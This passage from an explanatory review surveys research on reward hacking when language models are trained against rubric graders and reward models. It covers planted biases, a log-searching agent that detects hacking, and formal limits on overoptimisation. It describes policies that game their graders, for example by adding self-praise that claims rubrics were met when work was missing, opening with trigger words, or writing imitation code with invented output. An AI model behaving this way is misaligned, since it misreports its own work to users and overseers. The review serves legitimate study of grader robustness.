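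This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' account, because easy points come mostly from criteria that reward including something. It also shows that missing negative criteria are only part of the problem. A 10,000-character reply to a parent about a feverish baby could include correct advice to seek urgent care but make it very hard to find.

The reversal did not occur in every domain. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the original model in medicine, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, one preferred the original in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. In writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained policy.

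### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training runs, nobody knows the true quality of the answers or the full list of the grader's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, from Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities, has the name CHERRL. They start by dividing a grader's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into three parts:

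$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the grader's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a period in which average $B$ rises while average true quality stays flat or falls.

In a normal run a developer sees only $J$. CHERRL instead uses two judges, both built on the model Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the answer against its rubric. The other looks for a single feature, such as a certain phrase, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds it:

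$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The policy trains on $J_{\text{biased}}$, while the researchers also record $J_{\text{clean}}$. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the feature beats an answer with a clean score of 0.8 and no feature, so the bonus is large.

The clean score is only a proxy for true quality, because the clean judge has biases too. Two of the researchers hand-graded answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean judge is accurate enough to track trends in average scores, but not to measure small differences between answers.

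Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, a dataset for instruction following, and on HealthBench. They planted four biases in each, one per run:

- a lexical bias, which rewarded particular wording, such as "empower" in VerInstruct and "feel free" in HealthBench
- a tone bias, which rewarded kind wishes or reassurance at the end
- a format bias, which rewarded a fixed structure, such as a three-part layout
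- a self-praise bias, which rewarded statements that the answer was good or met the user's needs.

Six of the eight policies learned to exploit the bonus. During the runs, policies did not learn to exploit the tone bias in VerInstruct or the format bias in HealthBench.

Self-praise also appears when nobody has planted a bonus for it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the answers of a policy trained on rubrics increasingly included claims to have satisfied them, even when the derivation or explanation the user wanted was missing. When a judge told not to reward such claims alone regraded the answers, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Stricter instructions would probably lower the scores of honest answers too, so the claims may not account for the whole drop.

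### Which biases a policy finds first

Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the biased score had pulled away from the clean score and the planted feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The last column of the table gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began.

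| Task | Planted bias | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature tends to accompany good answers. Suppose self-praise appears in 20% of answers with a clean score above 0.5 and in 30% of the rest. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, so the odds ratio is 0.25/0.43 = 0.58. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

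Within each dataset, the policy learned features with higher odds ratios earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, the reward for quality makes it more frequent as a side effect, so the policy soon encounters the bonus. When a feature appears mostly in poor answers, the reward for quality works against it.

Six runs are few for such a claim, and further runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 did not clearly support it. Wang and colleagues say the pattern held, but the two biases they tested showed the opposite. With a bonus of 0.3, the format bias in VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias in HealthBench (0.88 compared with 0.79) but took hold later, at step 316 instead of step 133. The same happened with a bonus of 1.0. The two biases belong to different tasks, so the pattern could still hold within each task, but nobody has tested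 that at other bonus sizes.

How often the policy shows a feature before training may matter more. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges of mathematics answers. They could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the untrained policy produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. Wang and colleagues also guess that two of their biases had no effect because the rewarded features were rare. Instruction-following answers seldom end with kind wishes, so the policy would have had little chance to learn that they earn a bonus.

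### How fast the exploitation spreads

A policy that has found a grader's bias may still be slow to exploit it fully. In most of the CHERRL runs, use of the planted feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start of hacking. The exception was the format bias in VerInstruct, which spread slowly. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained policy produced the wording 100% of the time, the tone 99%, self-praise 95% and the format only 66%.

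A larger bonus didn't speed up the format bias. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, while the wording in HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps at every bonus size. The speed seems to have depended on the policy's skill, which would mean that more capable policies exploit complicated biases faster. This is still a guess, because the experiment had only one difficult feature.

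Whether the change is slow or fast, a developer would have trouble seeing it in any single answer. For example, a medical reply that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches the training log, compares early answers with late ones and estimates when hacking began, without access to the clean scores. Its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, with 82 of those from the gradual format run. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from one step at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

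### What the policies lost

Wang and colleagues also tested the finished policies on their main skill, with IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine.

| Training reward | IFBench, after VerInstruct training | HealthBench, after HealthBench training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With lexical bonus | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With format bonus | 27.3 | no hacking |
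| With tone bonus | no hacking | 43.2 |
| With self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

All three policies that exploited a bonus in VerInstruct were worse at following instructions than before training. In medicine, the lexical and tone biases removed much of the normal gain, but the policies still did slightly better than the untrained model. Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most harm in both tasks. A possible reason is that self-praise usually accompanies poor answers, as its low odds ratio indicates, so rewarding it may also make other habits of those answers more common.

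A general benchmark could have failed to show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained on clean scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewards some of the habits the policy learned from the biased reward.

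## Can automatic graders judge writing?

Prose is a good test of whether a grader can judge quality as well as factual accuracy. A careful reader can check the facts in a medical answer, but two introductions to the same scientific paper can state the same facts and still differ greatly in quality. Developers who use a language model to score essays or stories for training assume it can recognise such differences.

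### A missing section

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested this assumption at Meta with published computer-science papers. They removed one section at a time (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) and asked a language model to write a replacement. The model saw the rest of the paper and had to stay within about 15% of the original section's length. Without a limit, models wrote two or three times as much as the human authors, which tended to raise the models' scores.

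A judge model then read the paper with both versions of the section and chose the better one. It saw each pair in both orders, because judges often favour a version for its position in the pair. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as writer and judge. Depending on the combination of writer and judge, the judge preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases.

The result became more extreme when a judge scored the sections against rubrics generated for each paper, with the machine's version winning every time. The basic instructions for generating these rubrics asked for criteria that named the concrete claims, methods and results a good section must convey. A model can meet such criteria by packing the whole paper into its introduction, while a human author leaves most of the detail for later. The medical rubrics in the previous section had the same bias towards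 including more content.

Li and colleagues treat the human original as the better version, but they report no test in which people compared it with the Opus or GPT-5.6 version. Some researchers write poor introductions, so the judges may sometimes have been right to prefer the model's version. The team did use only the 13 best-written of 400 papers to fit and test rubrics, but the quality ratings came from Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1.

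In a smaller experiment, a blogger who drafts essays with an AI model's help compared human-written text with a model's rewrites, without knowing which was which. The blogger preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the judge model preferred it in 5%. This is only one person's taste, but the gap is large.

### Why reversing the verdict doesn't help

If a judge picks the human text only 5% of the time, a developer could reverse its verdicts to get a grader that picks it 95% of the time. That might work for telling human text from machine text, but in training the grader has to compare a policy's own drafts with each other. The judge can give a draft a low score for being plain or for making no sense, and reversing its verdicts would reward both kinds of draft.

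The blogger's objection is about choosing the best of several drafts. Let $F(s)$ be the share of drafts that score below $s$. The highest of $n$ drafts scores below $s$ with probability $F(s)^n$, and the lowest does so with probability $1-(1-F(s))^n$. These two distributions are mirror images only if the scores are distributed symmetrically around their median.

Suppose one draft in five is incoherent and the judge always ranks such drafts last. The lowest-scoring of five drafts is then incoherent 67% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the highest-scoring draft, which is incoherent only if all five are. Reinforcement learning that rewarded low scores would make this worse, because incoherent text is easy to produce and a policy could soon write nothing else.

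### Fitting a rubric to expert writing

Li and colleagues kept the same judge but changed the instructions for writing rubrics. Their method, RL-XAR, assumes that a good rubric should score expert writing above a model's attempt at the same section. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, revised the instructions over several rounds to widen this gap. In each round it received the average scores and, for each training example, the names of the criteria and the judge's brief reasons, but never the sections. Because the instructions had a length limit, it had to merge criteria instead of adding more.

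The researchers fitted the instructions on 32 sections from eight papers and checked them on 20 sections from five others. Muse Spark wrote the sections that competed with the human ones, generated the rubrics and judged the results. On the five held-out papers, the human sections started 4.2 points behind on a ten-point scale, moved ahead in the fourth round and led by 2.76 points in the fifth. Most of the change came from lower scores for the machine's sections, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7 over the run, while the human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

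The revised instructions nearly reverse the original ones. Keeping to the section's purpose now carries 35–40% of the weight, and a single minor detail that belongs elsewhere caps the score on that criterion at 5 out of 10. Leaving things out now counts as a sign of judgement. Many editors would agree with the general idea, but some of the rules are crude. For instance, an abstract loses points for giving exact results instead of describing broad gains, although many good abstracts state their main result as a number.

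Crude rules are a predictable risk of this method, because a rule based on any consistent difference between human and machine text widens the gap in scores, whether or not readers care about that difference. Li and colleagues told Kimi to rely on genuine quality. As a check, they also compared GPT-5.6's writing with sections from human papers. The human sections led by 0.37 points for low-quality papers, 0.95 for medium and 1.39 for high. A rubric that only detected machine authorship would probably have produced similar leads in all three groups. This evidence is weaker if Muse Spark's ratings also defined the groups, as seems likely.

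### What training on the fitted rubrics gained

The researchers used the fitted rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B on about 2,240 paper sections, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round of training, they fitted a second rubric generator to the policy's remaining weaknesses and trained again. They fitted a third only for testing. The table shows scores from a different judge, GPT-5.6, scaled so that the human sections score 10.

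| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics (test only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Li and colleagues rank each model by its lowest score, which puts the trained policy first. That lead depends on the first set of rubrics, which the policy was trained on. On the third set, which it was not trained on, it ties with Claude 5.5 Opus. Its score there still rose from 8.4 to 9.6, a large gain for a model of its size.

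The second set of rubrics shows how narrow a fitted rubric can be. Eight of the ten models in the full comparison scored above the human authors on it, so the problem that RL-XAR was meant to fix had returned. After the first round of training, the policy scored 11.0 on the first rubrics, but its score on the second set had fallen from 10.4 to 7.0. The second round only brought that score back to its starting level.

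The researchers also trained policies to continue stories and to write Wikipedia sections, with one round of rubric fitting for each. They fitted the story rubrics to less widely read novels by winners of the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes. The story policy's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of the next best model at 6.8. The Wikipedia policy's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Both tests used the same kind of rubric as training, so the story result in particular may overstate the improvement.

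The rubric score also didn't show that training had roughly doubled the length of the model's sentences, from an average of 13 words to 27. Sentences in the human passages averaged 17. To correct this, the researchers used a program to compare 12 features of each story, such as sentence length and the number of semicolons, with those of the human passage. A feature within one standard deviation of the human value earned full marks, and the marks fell steadily from there up to four standard deviations. Multiplying the rubric reward by the average of these marks brought the sentences down to about 20 words. The rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the change seems not to have affected the judge's grading, though most readers would notice it within a page.

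Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced in September 2026 that they had "solved the AI slop problem" ("slop" is the popular word for poor machine-written text). Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) notes that the human evidence for this consists of 38 judgements. The researchers preferred the trained policy's output in 16 of 18 comparisons of sections from their own papers and in 19 of 20 comparisons of story continuations.

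Results that lopsided are very unlikely to be luck, and the comparisons were blind. But the judges had designed the method and knew which faults it was supposed to remove. They also compared the trained policy only with its untrained version, which was a weak baseline, especially for stories. The judgements support the claim that training improved this model's writing, but they are not evidence that it writes as well as the human authors or the best commercial models.

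### Training a grader on readers' choices

A developer can also train the grader itself on people's preferences instead of fitting its instructions. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used votes from a Reddit forum where people write short stories in response to the same prompt. They paired stories with clearly different numbers of votes, and kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so that its lead couldn't come from longer exposure. They also balanced the pairs for length. Without that step, a small reward model learned to prefer the longer story in most cases.

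A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 43,827 pairs of stories, picked the more popular story in 78% of 2,480 newer pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge without this training, at 73%, and small open models scored 56–60%. Claude 3.7 dates from early 2025, so a current model might match the reward model.

Fein and colleagues trained another version of the grader to explain its choice before giving it, using explanations written by GPT-4.1, and its accuracy fell to 72%. They conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise to judgments of literary quality. But the drop may come from the explanations themselves, since a grader trained on them also learns to overlook what GPT-4.1 overlooks.

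The votes reflect the tastes of one forum. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that the winning stories often had a twist or a joke. In one, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the shampoo and washes her hair. A grader trained on such votes would be a poor choice for a developer who wants prize-winning novels.

It also did much worse on machine-written stories, the only kind a grader scores when it serves as the reward in training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowd-workers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. They preferred the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time, though even a modest grader should do well at telling the best of 64 stories from the worst. The crowd-workers may have had different tastes from the Reddit voters, or the stories may have been too alike for anyone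 to rank reliably. Either way, 78% accuracy on human writing is weak evidence of how useful the grader would be as a reward.

Experts' edits could provide more precise information than votes, because an edit shows which phrase the expert disliked and what they would have written instead. Fein and colleagues describe earlier work by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who collected experts' edits to passages written with AI. Fein and colleagues think such data are useful for revising style but not for comparing whole stories, because a story can fail without containing a bad sentence.

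### Overused words

Some habits of machine prose may come from the human preferences used in training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared Meta's small Llama 3.2 model before and after preference training. Both versions continued about 9,850 half-abstracts from medical papers published in 2020. The frequency of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and that of the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and it used all but one of these more often than the human authors did.

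The two versions differ in other ways too, such as training to follow instructions, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people like these words. They made 30 pairs of machine-written abstracts with the same content and nearly the same length, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and excluded nearly half of them for careless or incomplete work. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

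That preference is statistically significant but very small, though training could amplify it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% preference is a score gap of $\ln(0.524/0.476) \approx 0.096$. Llama's developers used direct preference optimisation, which in the ideal case multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from its starting point. A common value for $\beta$ is 0.1, so as a rough estimate, training could multiply the odds of an abstract full of these words by about 2.6.

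The measured preference would not explain an 80-fold increase in "nuanced". The experiment may understate the preference, because both abstracts in each pair came from the trained model and the researchers had removed notorious words such as "delve". But raters chose abstracts containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with chatbots. Preference training probably contributes to the overuse, but these ratings don't show that it is the main cause.

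### Ability, training data or instructions?

The blogger suspects that automatic judges favor machine prose because training on it taught them to score its style as good writing. This is plausible, since the same kind of preference training is used on both the models that write and the models that judge. A direct test would give the same pairs of texts to a judge before and after its preference training, but none of these studies did that.

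The evidence about instructions is stronger. Muse Spark's average preference switched to the human sections when only the instructions for its rubrics changed, so it could recognise those sections when given suitable instructions. The blogger also got better results by replacing the overall verdict with several critics that each looked for one kind of fault, and a program that counted telltale phrases. After the model's paragraphs had been revised several times against these graders, the blogger preferred them to the human ones in about half of 40 blind comparisons, despite recognising some of the originals.

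Finding good grading criteria seems harder than applying them. Muse Spark applied Kimi's criteria successfully, but when it replaced Kimi as the model that revised the instructions, it struggled to find any criteria that favoured the human sections.

Even with good instructions, grading fiction takes a capable judge. Using the same fitted story rubrics, GPT-5.6 scored the human passages 4.52 points above Muse Spark's and the large Qwen judge scored them 2.22 points above, but the smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored them 0.80 points below. On paper sections, Qwen3.5-27B scored the human writing 2.15 points higher, a slightly wider margin than GPT-5.6's. The fitted paper criteria include rules that a weak judge can apply almost mechanically, such as keeping exact results out of the abstract. It is much harder to write a rule for whether a paragraph sounds like the novelist who wrote the previous ten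 pages.

A strong judge's main fault, then, is its default standard for good writing, which better instructions can partly correct. A weak judge may fail even when given the right criteria.

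## How accurate must a grader be, and how far can it be optimised against?

All the graders described so far make mistakes, but training on their scores often improved the policy. How many mistakes training can tolerate depends largely on whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a grader should give 1 to a good answer and 0 to a bad one, but reverses its verdict at random with probability $p$. If $r$ is the correct reward, the expected reward is

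$$(1-p)\,r + p\,(1-r) = (1-2p)\,r + p$$

If the grader gets each verdict wrong with probability $p = 0.2$, a good answer earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2. The gap is 60% of what an error-free grader would give. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't restore it, because each noisy verdict is still a 1 or a 0. Training should therefore be slower but still favour good answers. At $p = 0.5$ the gap disappears, and above that training favours bad answers.

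A real grader may make one mistake more often than the other. If it passes a share $a$ of the bad answers and fails a share $b$ of the good ones, the gap is $J = 1 - a - b$.

Random errors are most disruptive on hard prompts. If only one answer in a group of eight is good and the error rate $p$ is 0.2, the grader passes an average of 0.8 good answers and 1.4 bad ones. Over many groups, training still favours good answers, but most of the passes in a typical group are mistakes. A developer can reduce these errors by taking the majority verdict of nine independent readings, which would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

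Suppose a grader adds 0.2 to any answer that praises itself, one of the habits Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded. An answer worth 0.5 then scores 0.7 and beats an honest answer worth 0.6. Nine readings would also average 0.7, so repeated grading doesn't help. If one answer in a hundred contains self-praise before training, the average error is 0.002, which could look negligible. But training makes self-praise more common because it is rewarded, so the average error grows.

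In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of error to a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the correct answers to these sums, so the researchers could measure the policy's true accuracy. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in one common format had a similar effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

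Undeserved passes were more harmful when the policy could learn to trigger them. One grader accepted nearly right answers, and by about step 50 it was passing almost everything and the policy had stopped improving. Another passed any answer containing the word "Certainly". *Checking the Checkers* reports that the policy learned to begin with that word and mostly kept its correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the required word was "python", the policy began writing imitation code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

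These outcomes depended on how often the untrained policy produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger added. The initial error rate predicted them poorly. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Chance also matters. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment with a language-model judge in which five of ten otherwise identical runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

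### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how grader errors affect training on simple Python problems. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with unit tests as the grader and reversed all the test results for a random share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the late-training score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without errors. At 30% it was about two points below that score, and at 40% and above it dropped sharply. Because the study was small, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

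Reversing all the results in a group with probability $p$ is a mild form of noise. It changes the sign of every advantage in that group, so the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one. Reversing individual results also creates false differences within a group, and at a rate of 10% it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

The researchers then replaced the unit tests with language models that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. A 30-billion-parameter grader led to a best score of 0.871, but a 4-billion-parameter one led to only 0.704. Each result comes from a single run, and the two graders differed in the number and pattern of their mistakes.

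Tolerance of grading errors also varies between policies. In an experiment that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, a Qwen2.5 model reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark with the rewards on 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although by the arithmetic it should only have learned more slowly. Undeserved passes seem to do more harm than undeserved failures. In a coding experiment with $J = 0.3$, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were undeserved passes and 16.0 when most were undeserved failures. It scored 20.8 with a correct grader.

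### When a proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy reward is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

Very few proxies meet this standard. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true values of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a proxy scores them 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.4. A policy that gives the best answer half the time and the worst the other half earns 0.5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, so the proxy is hackable even though it ranks the answers correctly.

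Skalse and colleagues proved that if a policy can assign any probabilities to its answers, this problem affects every proxy except a constant one or one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. (A constant true reward is also safe, since nothing can lower it.) The grader that rewards self-praise is hackable, but the random grader with $p = 0.2$ is not, because its expected reward is the true reward compressed into a narrower range, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

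This definition depends on whether a harmful change exists, regardless of whether training will find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the original policy, and such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it is worse than the original. The two definitions can classify the same run differently, because a policy can exploit its grader and still finish better than it started, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini.

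### How far a reward model can be optimised

The best-known measurements of this decline come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study that used models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the comparisons. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

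They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times more probable that answer is than it was under the original policy. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if nothing has changed. With $d$ as its square root, the gain in gold score from reinforcement learning followed

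$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ determines how soon the proxy's errors outweigh that gain.

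For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where the slope $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$ is zero, which is at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak gain is 1.36, at $d = e \approx 2.72$, or a KL divergence of $d^2 \approx 7.4$. If training continues, the gain falls back to zero at a KL divergence of about 55.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on up to 1,000 samples and correctly predicted the result for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both raised the peak. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the existence of a peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train no separate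 reward model, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

Ordinary noise can't explain the decline in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed and equal in variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for luck, so the expected gold score keeps rising, at half the rate of the proxy score. A fall requires either errors that depend on the answer or noise that isn't normally distributed.

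### When a penalty for drifting fails

Developers often try to keep the policy close to the original model by subtracting a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the two models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy didn't move as far from the original model, but its gold score at a given distance was no better.

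Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$, so one answer in 100 million has an error above 10,000. A new policy could give these answers 1% of its probability and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by at least about 100, while the KL divergence would be only

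$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.13$$

The penalty would barely increase, and users would barely notice the change, because 99% of answers would be the same as before. The policy would receive a huge reward without being any more useful. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise in average reward would require a divergence of at least 5,000.

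The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this failure is more a risk for future rewards than a problem with current ones. Rubric scores normally lie in a fixed range, so their errors can't be enormous. The policy still learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's rubric scores, even though they had a fixed range.

Later work has also linked the safe distance to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which true quality varies between answers with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they proved that the gain can't exceed

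$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2qM)\}}$$

where $q$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because a policy has no information about answers that appear in no comparison. If $q = 0.1$, then 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 7.6 and 10 million support about 14.5. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain by only 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on data fitted the results closely.

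### Can a cheap grader be good enough?

These laws describe reward models, but Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested graders that apply rubrics. They screened 52 language models and chose 12 as graders for training. They then trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts from HealthBench. They also trained the largest on finance and law prompts from PRBench, a similar test. They used three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as reference graders to measure each training grader's accuracy and score the finished policies.

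The table shows results for seven of the graders on HealthBench's harder prompts.

| Training grader | Agreement with reference graders | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
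| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A grader's agreement with the reference graders didn't reliably predict how well the policies trained with it would perform. Qwen3 Next 80B agreed with the reference graders far less often than GPT-OSS-20B did, but the 8B policies trained with each scored about the same. Qwen3 8B had respectable agreement, yet training with it left policies of every size worse than they were before training, and the researchers couldn't establish why. With LFM2 24B as the grader, the smallest policy's answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

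Part of the explanation may be that a mistake repeated across a whole group of answers lowers a grader's agreement but barely changes the advantages. Agreement also counts each verdict equally, even though one wrong verdict on a heavily weighted criterion can reverse the order of two answers. It was measured on a fixed set of answers, before any policy had adapted to the grader.

Replacing the reference graders with cheap ones would cut grading costs by an estimated 98.8% to 99.7%. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average 1.0 points below the best policy in each comparison. Choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% agreement led to an average gap of 2.7 points. With this rule, the gap on HealthBench's full mix of easier and harder prompts was 6.2 points, and the policy gained less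 than half of the available improvement.

The title overstates what these results show. The researchers chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing which policies did best, and they never trained a policy with a reference grader, so nobody knows how much a more expensive grader would have helped. They also did no controlled repeat runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. The choice of grader mattered a great deal for the smallest policy. On the full mix of prompts, only three of 11 graders raised its score above the 0.29 it had without training.

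There is no obvious minimum accuracy either. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of graders with reference answers, in which graders with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse, while those with at least 92% improved it. But on HealthBench, 65% accuracy was enough to improve the 8B policy.

A smaller, faster grader can sometimes be more accurate than a larger one. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a verdict from the model's internal activations. This grader matched GPT-4o's verdicts on science rubrics better than an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts out. The policy trained with the smaller grader scored 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the policy trained with the larger one. The larger grader also took 10.7 times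 as long to grade.

### Improvement from random rewards

A policy's improvement doesn't prove that its grader supplied useful information. *Spurious Rewards* (2025, summarised in *Checking the Checkers*) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which have $J = 0$ and so shouldn't favour right answers on average. The model's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

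Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition problems. Why Qwen improved is still unresolved. The original researchers think that clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the policy, strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another group suspects that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama managed 3.8%. A third group argues that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that strong models of other families can also improve this way.

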